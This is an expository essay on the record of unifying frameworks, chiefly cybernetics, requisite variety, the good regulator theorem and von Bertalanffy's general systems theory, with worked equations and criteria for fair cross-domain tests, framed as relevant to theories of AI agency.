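# The track record of unifying frameworks, from cybernetics to the free-energy principle, and what it means for theories of AI agency

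## What did these frameworks claim, and how can their record be judged?

A unifying framework is a theory that applies the same laws or principles to systems that different sciences study, such as cells, machines, markets and brains. Scientists have proposed a series of them since the 1940s. Most started with sound mathematics in one field, spread quickly to others, and attracted both high hopes and harsh criticism. Their record matters for artificial intelligence because some arguments about its risks rest on theories of the same form, which cover any system that pursues goals, whatever it is made of.

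The best-known frameworks, in rough order of appearance:

- In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which treated control and communication in animals and machines as a single subject with feedback at its centre.
- The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy proposed general systems theory, a search for principles that hold for systems as such, in *An Outline of General System Theory* (1950).
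- Claude Shannon's information theory, also of 1948, came out of communications engineering, and by the time of Boulding (1956), in *General Systems Theory*, researchers were applying it from biology to the social sciences.
- Catastrophe theory, which the French mathematician René Thom set out in a book of 1972, classifies the ways in which a smooth change in causes can produce a sudden jump in effects.
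- Ilya Prigogine, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1977, gave the name "dissipative structures" to ordered patterns that last only while energy or matter flows through them.
- Complexity science has its best-known home at the Santa Fe Institute, founded in 1984, where the computer scientist John Holland expected to find "general principles that govern all CAS behavior" (CAS are complex adaptive systems, the institute's name for systems of many interacting parts that change their behaviour with experience), as Horgan (1995), in *From Complexity to Perplexity*, reported.
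- The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced in the mid-2000s, began as what Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, describe as a suggested unified theory of the brain, and later grew to cover anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings.

Boulding, an economist sympathetic to the systems movement, acknowledged that "we always pay for generality by sacrificing content." He distinguished a modest aim, finding models that serve at least two fields, from a bold one, building a "system of systems" that would expose gaps in existing theory, much as the periodic table had pointed chemists to undiscovered elements. A framework can do well on the modest aim and badly on the bold one, and much of the argument over whether these frameworks "worked" comes from people who have different aims in mind.

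### Four kinds of claim

One equation is enough to show the differences. The logistic equation describes growth that feeds on itself until it meets a limit:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here *N* is the amount of something, *r* is its growth rate while it is still scarce, and *K* is the ceiling.

A *theorem* follows from the equation alone. Any positive starting amount approaches *K*, and an amount that starts small grows fastest when it reaches half of *K*. An observation cannot overturn this result, only show that a real system breaks the theorem's scope conditions, which are the assumptions that must hold for the theorem to apply. Here, *r* and *K* must stay constant, and growth must respond to crowding without delay.

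A *tool* is a method, measure or model form that people can use without assuming any universal law. An ecologist can fit the logistic curve to a yeast culture to estimate its maximum population without holding any view about growth in general. If the estimates are poor, she picks another curve.

An *empirical law within one field* is a claim about the world that measurements can refute. An example is the claim that yeast populations in a closed vessel grow logistically.

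An *empirical law across fields* is a much stronger claim. In *General System Theory*, von Bertalanffy (1968) compared three cases. A compound that catalyses its own formation forms more slowly as the raw material runs out. A population grows more slowly as the food per head falls. Railways bring traffic and industry, which create demand for more railways, until the country has as many as it can use. He took such parallels as signs of "general system laws" that hold whatever a system's parts are.

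The theorem falls far short of establishing a law that holds across fields, and von Bertalanffy knew the objection to such laws. The exponential law fits both radioactive decay and a dying population because it is one of the simplest differential equations. On this view, its reappearance is no more significant than two and two making four for both apples and galaxies. He replied that systems theory sought new mathematics for problems with a large but limited number of interacting parts, where the familiar equations fail. That is a fair defence of the research programme, but it doesn't support the shared growth curves, which are familiar equations. Later in the same book he grants that scientists have only a small stock of simple formulas, so laws of identical structure are bound to turn up in unrelated fields. He thought the parallels also arise because the things in question really are systems,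 but the small stock of formulas would produce many of the parallels anyway.

Horgan makes the same point with the bell curve, which describes both intelligence scores and the apparent luminosity of galaxies. Hardly anyone infers that the two have a common cause. By the central limit theorem, sums of many small independent influences tend towards a bell curve whatever the influences are.

Authors often switch between these kinds of claim, sometimes within a page. Von Bertalanffy announces laws that apply to any system of a certain type, then immediately describes his discipline as "in itself purely formal", comparable to probability theory. A purely formal discipline consists of theorems and tools. Laws about actual organisms and economies need evidence from those systems, however sound the mathematics is.

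### A fair test of a cross-domain prediction

A cross-domain prediction is a testable claim about one field derived from a framework developed in another. For a test of such a prediction to be fair, the prediction must be stated before the data come in, a rival explanation must predict something else, and the test must lie outside the framework's home field.

The requirement about timing is the most disputed of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that supports it. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results before the first flip, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory and have the same evidence for it, yet most people would much rather bet on the second person's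 prediction for the last flip, because she seems to have a reliable method.

Not everyone accepts that evidence counts for more when the hypothesis came first. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that the date of a hypothesis adds nothing to its value. He thought independent grounds were what mattered, and that hypotheses proposed in advance usually have some. The philosopher Colin Howson gave a counterexample in which someone repeatedly draws a ticket from an urn and puts it back, then proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as in the draws. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well.

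Howson seems right about the urn, but everybody knows how an urn works, and only one number is unknown. When someone applies an equation from chemistry to railways, the question is whether it describes railways at all, and a good fit does little to settle that when *r* and *K* are adjustable. Requiring claims to be stated in advance guards against that flexibility, with an exception for known evidence that the theorist did not use to build the theory, which philosophers call "use-novel". For example, astronomers had measured the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but on an influential view it still supports the theory because Einstein did not use it to construct the theory. Use-novelty is harder to verify than a dated forecast, because it depends on what the theorist had in mind.

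Karl Popper held that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory one would have expected something different. Alan Musgrave called a prediction novel if the best available rival theory does not also imply it. Nearly any theory on which growth eventually stops predicts some kind of S-shaped curve, so finding one in the growth of the railways is almost no evidence for the logistic law. The position of the steepest point is a better test, because the logistic equation puts it at 50% of the ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, another common S-shaped curve, puts it at about 37%. A forecaster who had committed to 50% while the network was still young, and turned out right, would have some evidence for the logistic law.

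A unifying framework needs testing outside its home field more because it claims to apply across fields than because of the philosophy of prediction. If a theory developed in physiology correctly predicts another physiological result, that supports it as a law of physiology. Only success in other fields bears on whether the law applies across them. Historical cases that meet some of these demands but not others still count as evidence, though weaker evidence.

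### Four verdicts

Four verdicts then cover the possible outcomes for a claim:

- *Held in several fields*: its predictions passed tests of this kind in at least two fields outside the one where it began. Newton's law of gravitation, which von Bertalanffy himself cites, is the model case, since one law covers the falling apple, the planets and the tides.
- *Held in a limited field*: it survived testing in its home field, or in one other, or only in systems that meet narrow scope conditions.
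- *Failed*: the data went against it, or a rival explanation did clearly better.
- *Not testable as stated*: no observation could conflict with it until somebody adds assumptions that the framework does not supply.

Each verdict applies to a single claim, so one framework can have several. A theorem needs a proof, not a verdict, but the claim that real systems satisfy its conditions does need a verdict.

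Calling a framework "not testable as stated" is not necessarily a criticism. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) likens the principle to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics and says that it is not a falsifiable theory of how things behave. It yields a falsifiable theory once a modeller commits to a specific model of how a given system's observations arise. But different applications make different commitments, as *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) points out, so it is hard to know what a failure in one of them would count against. Such a principle can still lose its standing, though more slowly, because how much of the world it covers is an empirical question. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) remarks that physicists would now regard the principle of least action as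 a mathematical curiosity if most physical systems had turned out not to be derivable from it.

Lists of failed unifying frameworks can mislead because they leave out successes and forgotten failures. *The rise and fall of catastrophe theory applications in economics* recounts that Horgan, who dismissed such movements as fads, grouped cybernetics, catastrophe theory, chaos theory and complexity theory as "the four C's". These are all famous disappointments. Successful unifications tend to be left out because people come to think of them simply as physics. The physicist Philip Anderson, who doubted that a general theory of complex systems would ever arrive, still told Horgan that thermodynamics, statistical mechanics and quantum mechanics have "very wide generality". Some failures are left out because few people now remember them, such as Alexander Bogdanov's *Tektology*, a universal science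 of organisation that he began to publish in Russia before the First World War.

So nobody can calculate a failure rate from the famous cases. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, mentions the same gap in the debate over whether successful theories are true, where there is no information on how often true theories occur among all the theories ever proposed. The seven frameworks listed above are also not a random sample. They can show which sorts of claim held up in other fields and what went wrong with the rest, but not how likely the next framework is to fail.

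### Attractors, entropy and power laws

An *attractor* is a state or cycle towards which a system moves from nearby starting points. The ceiling *K* in the logistic equation is an attractor. If *K* is 100, a population of 90 grows and a population of 110 shrinks until each reaches 100. A population of zero also stays constant, but zero is not an attractor, because a population of two moves away from it. A pendulum clock's attractor is a cycle. If the pendulum is nudged, the mechanism brings it back to its usual swing. A pendulum with no friction and no mechanism has no attractor, because it would keep the new swing. We can work out mathematically whether an equation has an attractor, but we need measurements to tell whether an economy or an embryo has one.

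*Entropy* has two senses. In information theory it is average uncertainty, in bits. Von Bertalanffy explains the unit with the game of Twenty Questions: one yes-or-no answer decides between two possibilities, two answers between four, three between eight, so picking one out of eight equally likely things takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. When the possibilities have unequal probabilities *p*, the general formula is

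$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

In thermodynamics, entropy is the quantity that cannot fall in an isolated system. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for it is $S = k \ln W$, where *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside and *k* is a constant of nature. For example, five red and five blue beads in a row have 252 possible arrangements, and only two of those separate the colours completely, so shaking the row nearly always leaves a mixture. With as many beads as there are molecules in a cup of tea, shaking would always leave a mixture for practical purposes. A refrigerator or a living body is not isolated, so it can lower its own entropy as long as the entropy of its surroundings rises by at least as much.

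"Entropy" and "information" aren't made interchangeable by the fact that both formulas take the logarithm of a number of possibilities, or because physicists can treat thermodynamic entropy as missing information about molecules. Von Bertalanffy infers from the likeness of the formulas that information is "a measure of order or of organization". But by Shannon's measure, a page of random letters has more information per letter than any page of English prose, though few would call it better organised. Letters picked at random from an alphabet of 26 have 4.7 bits each, and English letters have fewer because they are partly predictable.

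A *power law* is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, $y = Cx^a$. The fixed power *a* is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log y = \log C + a \log x$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope *a*. That is why people plot power laws on logarithmic axes, where each equal step along the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Suppose that someone counts events by size:

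| Size | Number of events | Log₁₀ of size | Log₁₀ of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each tenfold increase in size cuts the number a hundredfold. In the two right-hand columns, the number falls by 2 each time size rises by 1, so the slope is −2, and so is the exponent.

An exponential curve also fits the first two rows. Between sizes 1 and 10, it stays within a factor of about three and a half of the power law, a difference that noisy data can easily hide. At size 100, the power law gives one event and the exponential gives about 10⁻¹⁸, which is effectively none. A straight line on logarithmic axes therefore means little until we know how many factors of ten it spans and whether anyone tried a different curve on the same points.

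## Did cybernetics show that feedback explains purpose?

Cybernetics grew out of wartime gunnery. Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would use an aircraft's track to predict where the plane would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). They then wrote a seven-page philosophical essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. It argued that purpose is a respectable scientific concept, that some machines have purposes as animals do, and that purposeful behaviour depends on negative feedback, in which a signal measuring a system's distance from a target corrects its action.

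Teleology, the explanation of things by their goals, was distrusted at the time because it seemed to put the cause after the effect. If a hand moves to bring a glass to the mouth, the drink, which hasn't happened yet, appears to explain the movement. Feedback removes this puzzle because the distance still to go steers the hand at each moment, and that distance exists now. So the essay gave a good account of how something can home in on a target. It did much less to explain what makes something a target, and critics faulted it for that gap.

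### The 1943 argument

Rosenblueth and colleagues studied objects by their inputs and outputs, ignoring internal structure, and counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. They then narrowed this broad category with a series of yes-or-no questions, each applied only to behaviour that got a "yes" on the previous one.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | An animal running | A thrown stone |
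| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed at a final condition? | A target-seeking torpedo | A roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct the action on the way? | A machine that steers towards a moving light | A snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object aim at where its target will be? | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba following a source |

A clock counts as purposeless, even though somebody made it for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed toward a final condition. Prediction comes in degrees. A cat chasing a mouse forecasts the mouse's path, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to forecast the paths of both the target and the stone.

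The decisive step in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is the claim that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal must arrive at some time. This is hard to reconcile with the example of a snake striking at a frog, which the paper classes as purposeful even though the strike is too fast for feedback to alter. The claim holds only if the snake's first sight of the frog counts as feedback, but by that standard aiming a rifle also involves feedback. The paper is more convincing where it reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour that is controlled, while under way, by its error relative to the goal.

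The second question also depends heavily on the word "interpret". Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purpose was "operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept because of voluntary action. Someone who picks up a glass of water chooses the purpose and the muscles follow, and they took this to be a physiological fact that doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation.

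### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose that a hand is 10 cm to the right of a glass, and that each step corrects a fraction *k* of the remaining error *e*:

$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n$$

Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. A negative error means that the hand has gone past the glass.

| Step | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
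| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −33.75 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 50.63 |

With *k* = 0.5, the hand approaches its target from one side. With *k* = 1.5, it overshoots every time, but each error is half the size of the last, so it still settles. With *k* = 2.5, it overshoots so far that the error grows by half at every step. The loop settles for any *k* between 0 and 2.

Delay narrows that range. If each correction uses the error from one step earlier, the loop settles only when *k* is below 1. A value of 1.5, which was safe without the delay, now gives errors of 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5 and 36.25. At the third error, the hand is 5 cm too far left, but the correction responds to the previous reading of 10 cm to the right and pushes it further left. Engineers say the feedback turns from negative to positive at certain frequencies, and the 1943 essay uses the same language.

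Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots by more each time and finally misses. They compared this failure with the movements of patients who have a diseased cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Such a patient has no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This hypothesis applied an idea from machinery to the brain. Neurologists already knew about the tremor, so a fair test would need new evidence about what the cerebellum does.

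### Who decides what the goal is?

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the essay almost line by line in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted, for instance, that under the essay's definition a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in their reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, that there was little in the essay "to which he does not emphatically object". *Philosophy of Science* published the critique, the reply and a rejoinder together in its October 1950 issue.

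Some of this was quibbling, but the objection about goals that do not exist was serious. In the 1943 definition, a purposeful object works towards a definite relation in space or time with another object or event, guided by signals from the goal. But a man who digs for treasure on an island where nobody ever buried any is acting on purpose, even though there is no treasure to send him signals.

An engineer can reply that the target is inside the system. A thermostat set to 30 °C, in a house that the boiler can only heat to 22 °C, keeps the boiler on because it compares the room's temperature with a stored setting. This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up part of the 1943 method. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant to identify purpose from input and output alone, and finding the setting requires looking inside the thermostat, or at least at its dial.

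Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A marble in a bowl of syrup illustrates his point well. If pushed aside, it creeps back at a speed roughly proportional to its distance from the bottom, so the equation above describes it too. The 1943 scheme excludes the marble because gravity supplies the energy, but it is odd for purpose to depend on where the energy comes from.

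Rosenblueth and Wiener answered with the example of a car that follows a man down a road to run him over, in a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or mechanical sense organs and controls steered it. Perhaps it would make no difference to the man, but they had told their readers the car's goal at the start. When nobody supplies the goal, experiments can help identify it. A torpedo that seeks ships and one that seeks engine noise behave alike until a ship tows a noisemaker, when the first hits the ship and the second hits the decoy. Such tests narrow down the possible goals, which partly answers Taylor, but they don't show that having a goal is nothing more than having a feedback loop.

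Philosophers still disagree about whether feedback explains purpose. In *Teleology*, Tugby treats goal-directedness as a real feature of the world that cannot be reduced to anything else.

### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, asked what a regulator needs to succeed, a question that mathematics could settle. According to his law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a regulator with few responses can't cancel many different disturbances.

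Suppose that a house loses between 0 and 5 whole degrees overnight, and that its heater can put back 0, 1 or 2. There are six disturbances and three responses. The heater can fully make up losses of 0, 1 and 2 degrees. It can also bring losses of 3, 4 and 5 to a single result, 3 degrees down. No policy can do with fewer than two outcomes. At any one setting, different losses give different final temperatures, so three settings can bring at most three losses to the same temperature. In general:

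$$\text{number of outcomes} \ge \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}$$

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so here at least log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit of variety remains.

This is a theorem, and it applies to any regulator for which different disturbances have different results when the response is fixed. Thick walls break this condition, because they can keep a house at nearly the same temperature through a range of cold nights without a heater. The law also concerns only the number of different outcomes, not how good they are. By that measure, leaving the house 3 degrees colder after a loss of 3 is better than turning the heater up to full, which would spread the bad nights over three different temperatures, even though anyone living there would turn it up.

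### What the good regulator theorem proves

Ashby's best-known later claim, that building a model is a necessary part of regulation, is much bolder. Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the paper has been cited more than 1,700 times and that people still debate whether it shows what its title says.

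In the proof, a system has states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator chooses an action, with probabilities that may depend on the state, and the state and action together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as minimizing the entropy of the outcomes.

Suppose a regulator faces two equally likely states and can take two actions. In state 1, action A leads to outcome X and action B to outcome Y. In state 2 the outcomes are swapped. A regulator that always picks B in state 2, and picks A nine times out of ten in state 1, gets X 95% of the time, so the outcomes have an entropy of about 0.29 bits. If it always picks A in state 1, the entropy drops to zero.

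The general proof uses the same argument. If a regulator sometimes reaches one outcome and sometimes another from the same state, shifting probability towards the more common outcome lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can choose at random only between actions that lead to the same outcome, so always picking one of them leaves the entropy unchanged. The regulator then follows a rule that assigns one action to each state.

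So the theorem says that the simplest of the regulators that minimise outcome entropy choose their actions as a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this function a model. That is a long way from the title:

- It doesn't cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby themselves say that some equally successful regulators are not models, only "unnecessarily complex".
- The function may be trivial. A regulator that does the same thing in every state qualifies, and so does one that merely copies the state, as Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*.
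- The proof lets the regulator see the state perfectly, so it has no need to work anything out. Even with less direct information, Wentworth argues, the result shows only that the regulator acts as if it had first reconstructed the state, which says nothing definite about its insides.
- Low entropy isn't the same as good results. In the example, always getting Y scores as well as always getting X, even if Y is a plane crash.

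Conant and Ashby saw part of the danger, writing that there were so many definitions of likeness that one might assert almost anything and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". Yet they concluded that the brain must model its environment and that this was no longer open to question, although their theorem doesn't support that conclusion.

Wentworth reaches a stronger conclusion by making stronger assumptions. The regulator must decide optimally, receive information in at least two stages and store as little as it can. The later information determines its task, and the possible tasks must be varied enough that any difference in what the regulator should believe matters for at least one of them. What it stores must then be equivalent to the probabilities it should assign to the system's states, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. The same idea appears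 in later theorems about world models in capable AI agents.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, repaired the theorem differently. They started from the fact that researchers in artificial life had built many agents that do their jobs with no apparent model. They define a good regulator by a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then treat each state of the agent as a belief about its environment.

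A simple thermostat shows how this works. It turns the heater on at 20 °C and off at 23 °C. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. Once the cycle is running, the room is always between 20 and 22 °C when the heater is on, and between 21 and 23 °C when it is off. An observer may therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 22 °C, and this reading stays consistent as the temperature changes.

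This theorem covers every good regulator, but very little is needed to count as a model. By the same reasoning, even a doorstop "believes" that its surroundings are in an acceptable state, and this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that such models are trivial, and they reject the advice to begin every design by building a model. They also hold that the beliefs and goals belong as much to the observer as to the system, and that another observer might assign different ones. They thereby concede much of what Taylor said about purpose in 1950.

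### Engineering and physiology

The mathematics of feedback was sound, and much of it was older than cybernetics. James Clerk Maxwell analysed the stability of steam-engine governors in 1868, and Harry Nyquist analysed the stability of feedback amplifiers in 1932. Cybernetics added the claim that the same analysis applies to living things. In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener called the role of feedback in both engineering and biology well established.

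The neurologist Lawrence Stark ran one of the better tests in the late 1950s. The pupil contracts in bright light, which reduces the light reaching the retina, so it forms a negative feedback loop. Stark measured the strength and delay of the response and used engineers' methods to calculate how fast the pupil would oscillate if the loop were much stronger. He then strengthened it by aiming a narrow beam at the pupil's edge, where a slight contraction shuts out most of the light and a slight widening lets it back in. The pupil oscillated at about the predicted rate. This is good evidence because the prediction came from engineering and preceded the result.

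The idea about the cerebellum has had a more mixed history. Neuroscientists still connect cerebellar damage with poorly timed corrections. But many now think much of the cerebellum's work is to predict the results of movements, because signals from the limbs and eyes arrive too late to steer a fast movement by feedback alone.

Ashby himself came to think less of feedback, and he and Conant call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because the error has to happen before anything corrects it. A cow's brain, for example, has a centre that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. But if icy air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold first, and its blood temperature rises without falling beforehand. This counts against the claim that all purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback, at least if feedback means correction of an error.

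The claim that delayed or excessive correction makes a feedback loop unstable therefore held only for machines and bodily reflexes whose responses researchers can measure. The claim that purpose is feedback is not testable as stated, because it depends on what people agree to call a purpose, which measuring a loop cannot settle.

### Why Wiener doubted that it would work for societies

The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged Wiener to work on social problems. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) shared their sense of urgency but not their hopes. Good statistics require long runs of data under steady conditions, and he thought societies change too fast to provide them. For example, he saw little point in pooling steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process transformed the industry.

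He also thought social scientists are too close to what they study. An astronomer can't disturb a star, but an anthropologist may permanently change a community, and investigating the stock market is likely to upset it. So social scientists may have caused part of what they observe. Wiener wrote about feedback in society and denied that free competition reliably corrects itself, but he didn't expect the mathematics to give social science anything like the precision of the natural sciences.

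In terms of the loop, his reasons are that somebody has to know the target and *k* has to stay the same long enough to measure. A central bank that raises interest rates when inflation goes above 2% runs a feedback loop with a published target, so the model is a useful tool there. But firms and lenders who know the bank's rule act on it in advance, so an economist's estimate of *k* from one decade may be wrong in the next. A whole society doesn't have an agreed target.

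The engineer Jay Forrester and others later built feedback models of cities and of the world economy anyway. But they never got from cybernetics a social law with a measured *k* and a record of successful predictions, as Stark had for the pupil. The claim that feedback keeps societies on course cannot be tested until someone specifies whose target is meant and how the correction works. The hope of building a mathematical social science on that claim failed largely for the reasons Wiener had given in 1948.

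## Did general systems theory find laws shared by organisms and societies?

Ludwig von Bertalanffy was more hopeful than Wiener about bringing mathematics into the social sciences. He thought his fellow biologists neglected the organisation of living things, and from that concern he developed a general theory of systems. He objected when people took this theory for a branch of cybernetics, because he saw systems that regulate themselves by feedback as only a special case.

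His main evidence was what he called isomorphic laws, equations of the same form in different sciences. Physicists already had some. He notes in his 1950 outline, quoted in *Beginnings of General System Theory*, that the same differential equations describe the flow of liquids, heat and electric current in a wire. He looked for similar matches between organisms and societies and found many. But most of them recur for reasons that have little to do with organisms or societies, and attempts to test bolder claims gave weak or ambiguous support.

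### Open systems

Von Bertalanffy called a system closed if no material enters or leaves it, and open if material does. Physical chemists had mostly studied closed systems, such as a sealed flask whose contents react until they reach equilibrium. A living body takes in food and gives off waste, and never reaches such an equilibrium. Its composition stays roughly constant while its material changes, a condition he called a steady state.

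His simplest example is a substance that enters a tank at a constant rate *E*, while a fraction *k* of whatever is there reacts and leaves:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = E - kQ$$

The amount *Q* stops changing when inflow equals outflow, which happens when *Q* is *E*/*k*. If 10 grams enter every hour and *k* is 0.5 per hour, this steady amount is 20 grams. A tank that starts empty holds 17.3 grams after four hours, and a tank that starts with 50 grams holds 24.1. After ten hours they hold 19.9 and 20.2 grams.

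Von Bertalanffy called this ability to reach the same end from different beginnings *equifinality*, and he used the idea to argue against the German biologist Hans Driesch. Driesch had found that a normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, from half of a divided one, or from two fused eggs. He concluded that no physical process could do this and that a soul-like factor must guide the embryo. Von Bertalanffy replied that any open system that reaches a steady state must show equifinality, so the embryos don't violate the laws of physics.

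That is a good reply to Driesch, because a tank of chemicals is enough to refute the claim that physics forbids such behaviour. It explains much less about embryos, and von Bertalanffy admitted that nobody could trace the steps from an egg to an animal. The theorem also holds only if the system has a single stable steady state. A shallow lake is an open system, but it can stay clear or stay choked with algae, depending on how it started. Some closed systems also reach the same end state from different starting points. In a sealed flask where A turns into B and back, the final mixture is the same whether the flask starts with pure A or the same quantity of pure B.

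Ecologists took up the idea of equifinality. In 1953 Robert Whittaker described how different initial vegetations can develop into similar mature plant communities, which von Bertalanffy considered a striking example. But ecologists had been writing about such convergence for decades, so the theory named a known pattern rather than predicting a new one.

### Growth laws from algebra

The best illustration of an isomorphic law in *General System Theory* is a derivation of two growth curves that starts from almost nothing. Suppose that the growth rate of some quantity *Q* depends only on how much of it there is now:

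$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = f(Q)$$

Nothing has been assumed about what *Q* measures. If *f* is smooth enough, a Taylor series can express it as a sum of powers of *Q*:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = a_0 + a_1Q + a_2Q^2 + a_3Q^3 + \dots$$

If nothing arises spontaneously, growth must be zero when *Q* is zero, so *a*₀ is zero. Keeping only the first remaining term gives

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = a_1Q, \qquad Q = Q_0e^{a_1t}$$

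which is exponential growth when *a*₁ is positive and exponential decay when it is negative. Keeping two terms, with *a*₁ = *r* and *a*₂ = −*r*/*K*, gives

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = rQ - \frac{r}{K}Q^2 = rQ\left(1-\frac{Q}{K}\right)$$

which is the logistic equation, with its S-shaped curve and its ceiling at *K*.

Von Bertalanffy called these examples mathematically trivial but thought they illustrated an important point. He wrote that such laws are "a priori" because a theorist can derive them without specifying whether *Q* stands for molecules, animals or publications about fruit flies. He took this to demonstrate that a general system theory exists.

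The same fact is a reason not to infer a shared cause from the curves. When *Q* is small, *Q*² is much smaller, so the first term dominates whatever the rest of *f* looks like. Almost anything that multiplies in proportion to itself while it is scarce will therefore grow exponentially at first. Bacteria do so because cells divide, and savings do so because banks pay interest on interest, so the shared curve shows only that both growth rates have a first term.

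The logistic curve has a further problem. Dropping the higher terms is a good approximation only near zero, but the ceiling is a long way from zero, and that is where those terms matter. For instance, suppose that the true rate is

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = rQ\left(1-\frac{Q^2}{K^2}\right)$$

This also starts exponentially and levels off at *K*, but its *Q*² term is zero, so von Bertalanffy's second approximation would have no ceiling. Its growth is fastest at about 58% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic curve. If *a*₂ is positive, growth in the second approximation speeds up until *Q* becomes infinite in a finite time. The algebra therefore gives good grounds to expect an exponential start, but only measurements can show that a real system follows the logistic curve to the end.

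A second family of laws came from two parts of a system that grow exponentially at different rates. Eliminating time from their equations shows that the size of one part is proportional to a power of the size of the other. If an organ grows at 4% a month and the body grows at 6%, the organ's size is proportional to the body's size raised to the power of two-thirds. Von Bertalanffy put the economist Vilfredo Pareto's law of incomes in the same family, because the number of people with a given income is also a power of that income, and he said the explanation was similar. But Pareto's law describes how incomes are distributed at one time, not how two quantities grow together, so the derivation doesn't apply to it.

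### Companies as organisms

Von Bertalanffy was careful about analogies in principle. He called them scientifically worthless when they rested only on similar appearances, as in comparisons of a growing plant to a growing crystal. But he thought "homologies", in which the causes differ but the laws have the same form, could be useful models. For example, physicists once calculated the flow of heat correctly by treating heat as a fluid, although no such fluid exists. Von Bertalanffy reserved "explanation" for the specific laws of a particular kind of object, so by his own scheme an isomorphic law is not yet an explanation.

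He was less careful with particular cases. He wrote that simple growth laws in manufacturing companies, cities and the division of labour prove the comparison with organisms correct "in these respects". His best evidence was work by Mason Haire (1959), who found that companies which departed from their growth curve soon returned to it, and who suspected "inexorable forces". This could be a fair test if the curve was fitted to a company's early years and the later years then followed it. But a curve fitted to the company's whole history would run through the middle of the data, so the company would return to it after departures anyway.

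Specialisation is a more revealing example because von Bertalanffy's mathematics doesn't fit the societies he applies it to. He supposes that the interactions among a system's parts weaken over time. The equations then split into separate chains, and the system can no longer make up for damage as a whole. Something like this happens in embryos, whose regions gradually become committed to forming particular organs. He says similar considerations apply to societies in which each member has one job. But a baker who depends on a miller and a lorry driver interacts with other people more than a subsistence farmer does. Specialised societies may well be fragile, but if so, it is because their members depend so heavily on each other, whereas his equations describe parts that interact less over time.

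### Buck's objection

The philosopher R. C. Buck criticized the logic of general systems theory in a chapter of Feigl and Scriven's *Foundations of Science and the Concepts of Psychology and Psychoanalysis* (1956). He argued that anything could count as a system, so calling something a system gives no information about it. The philosopher Carl Hempel had raised a related doubt in a 1951 symposium in *Human Biology*. He argued that noticing that two laws have the same form doesn't deepen our understanding of either field, because only research in a field can show whether a law applies there.

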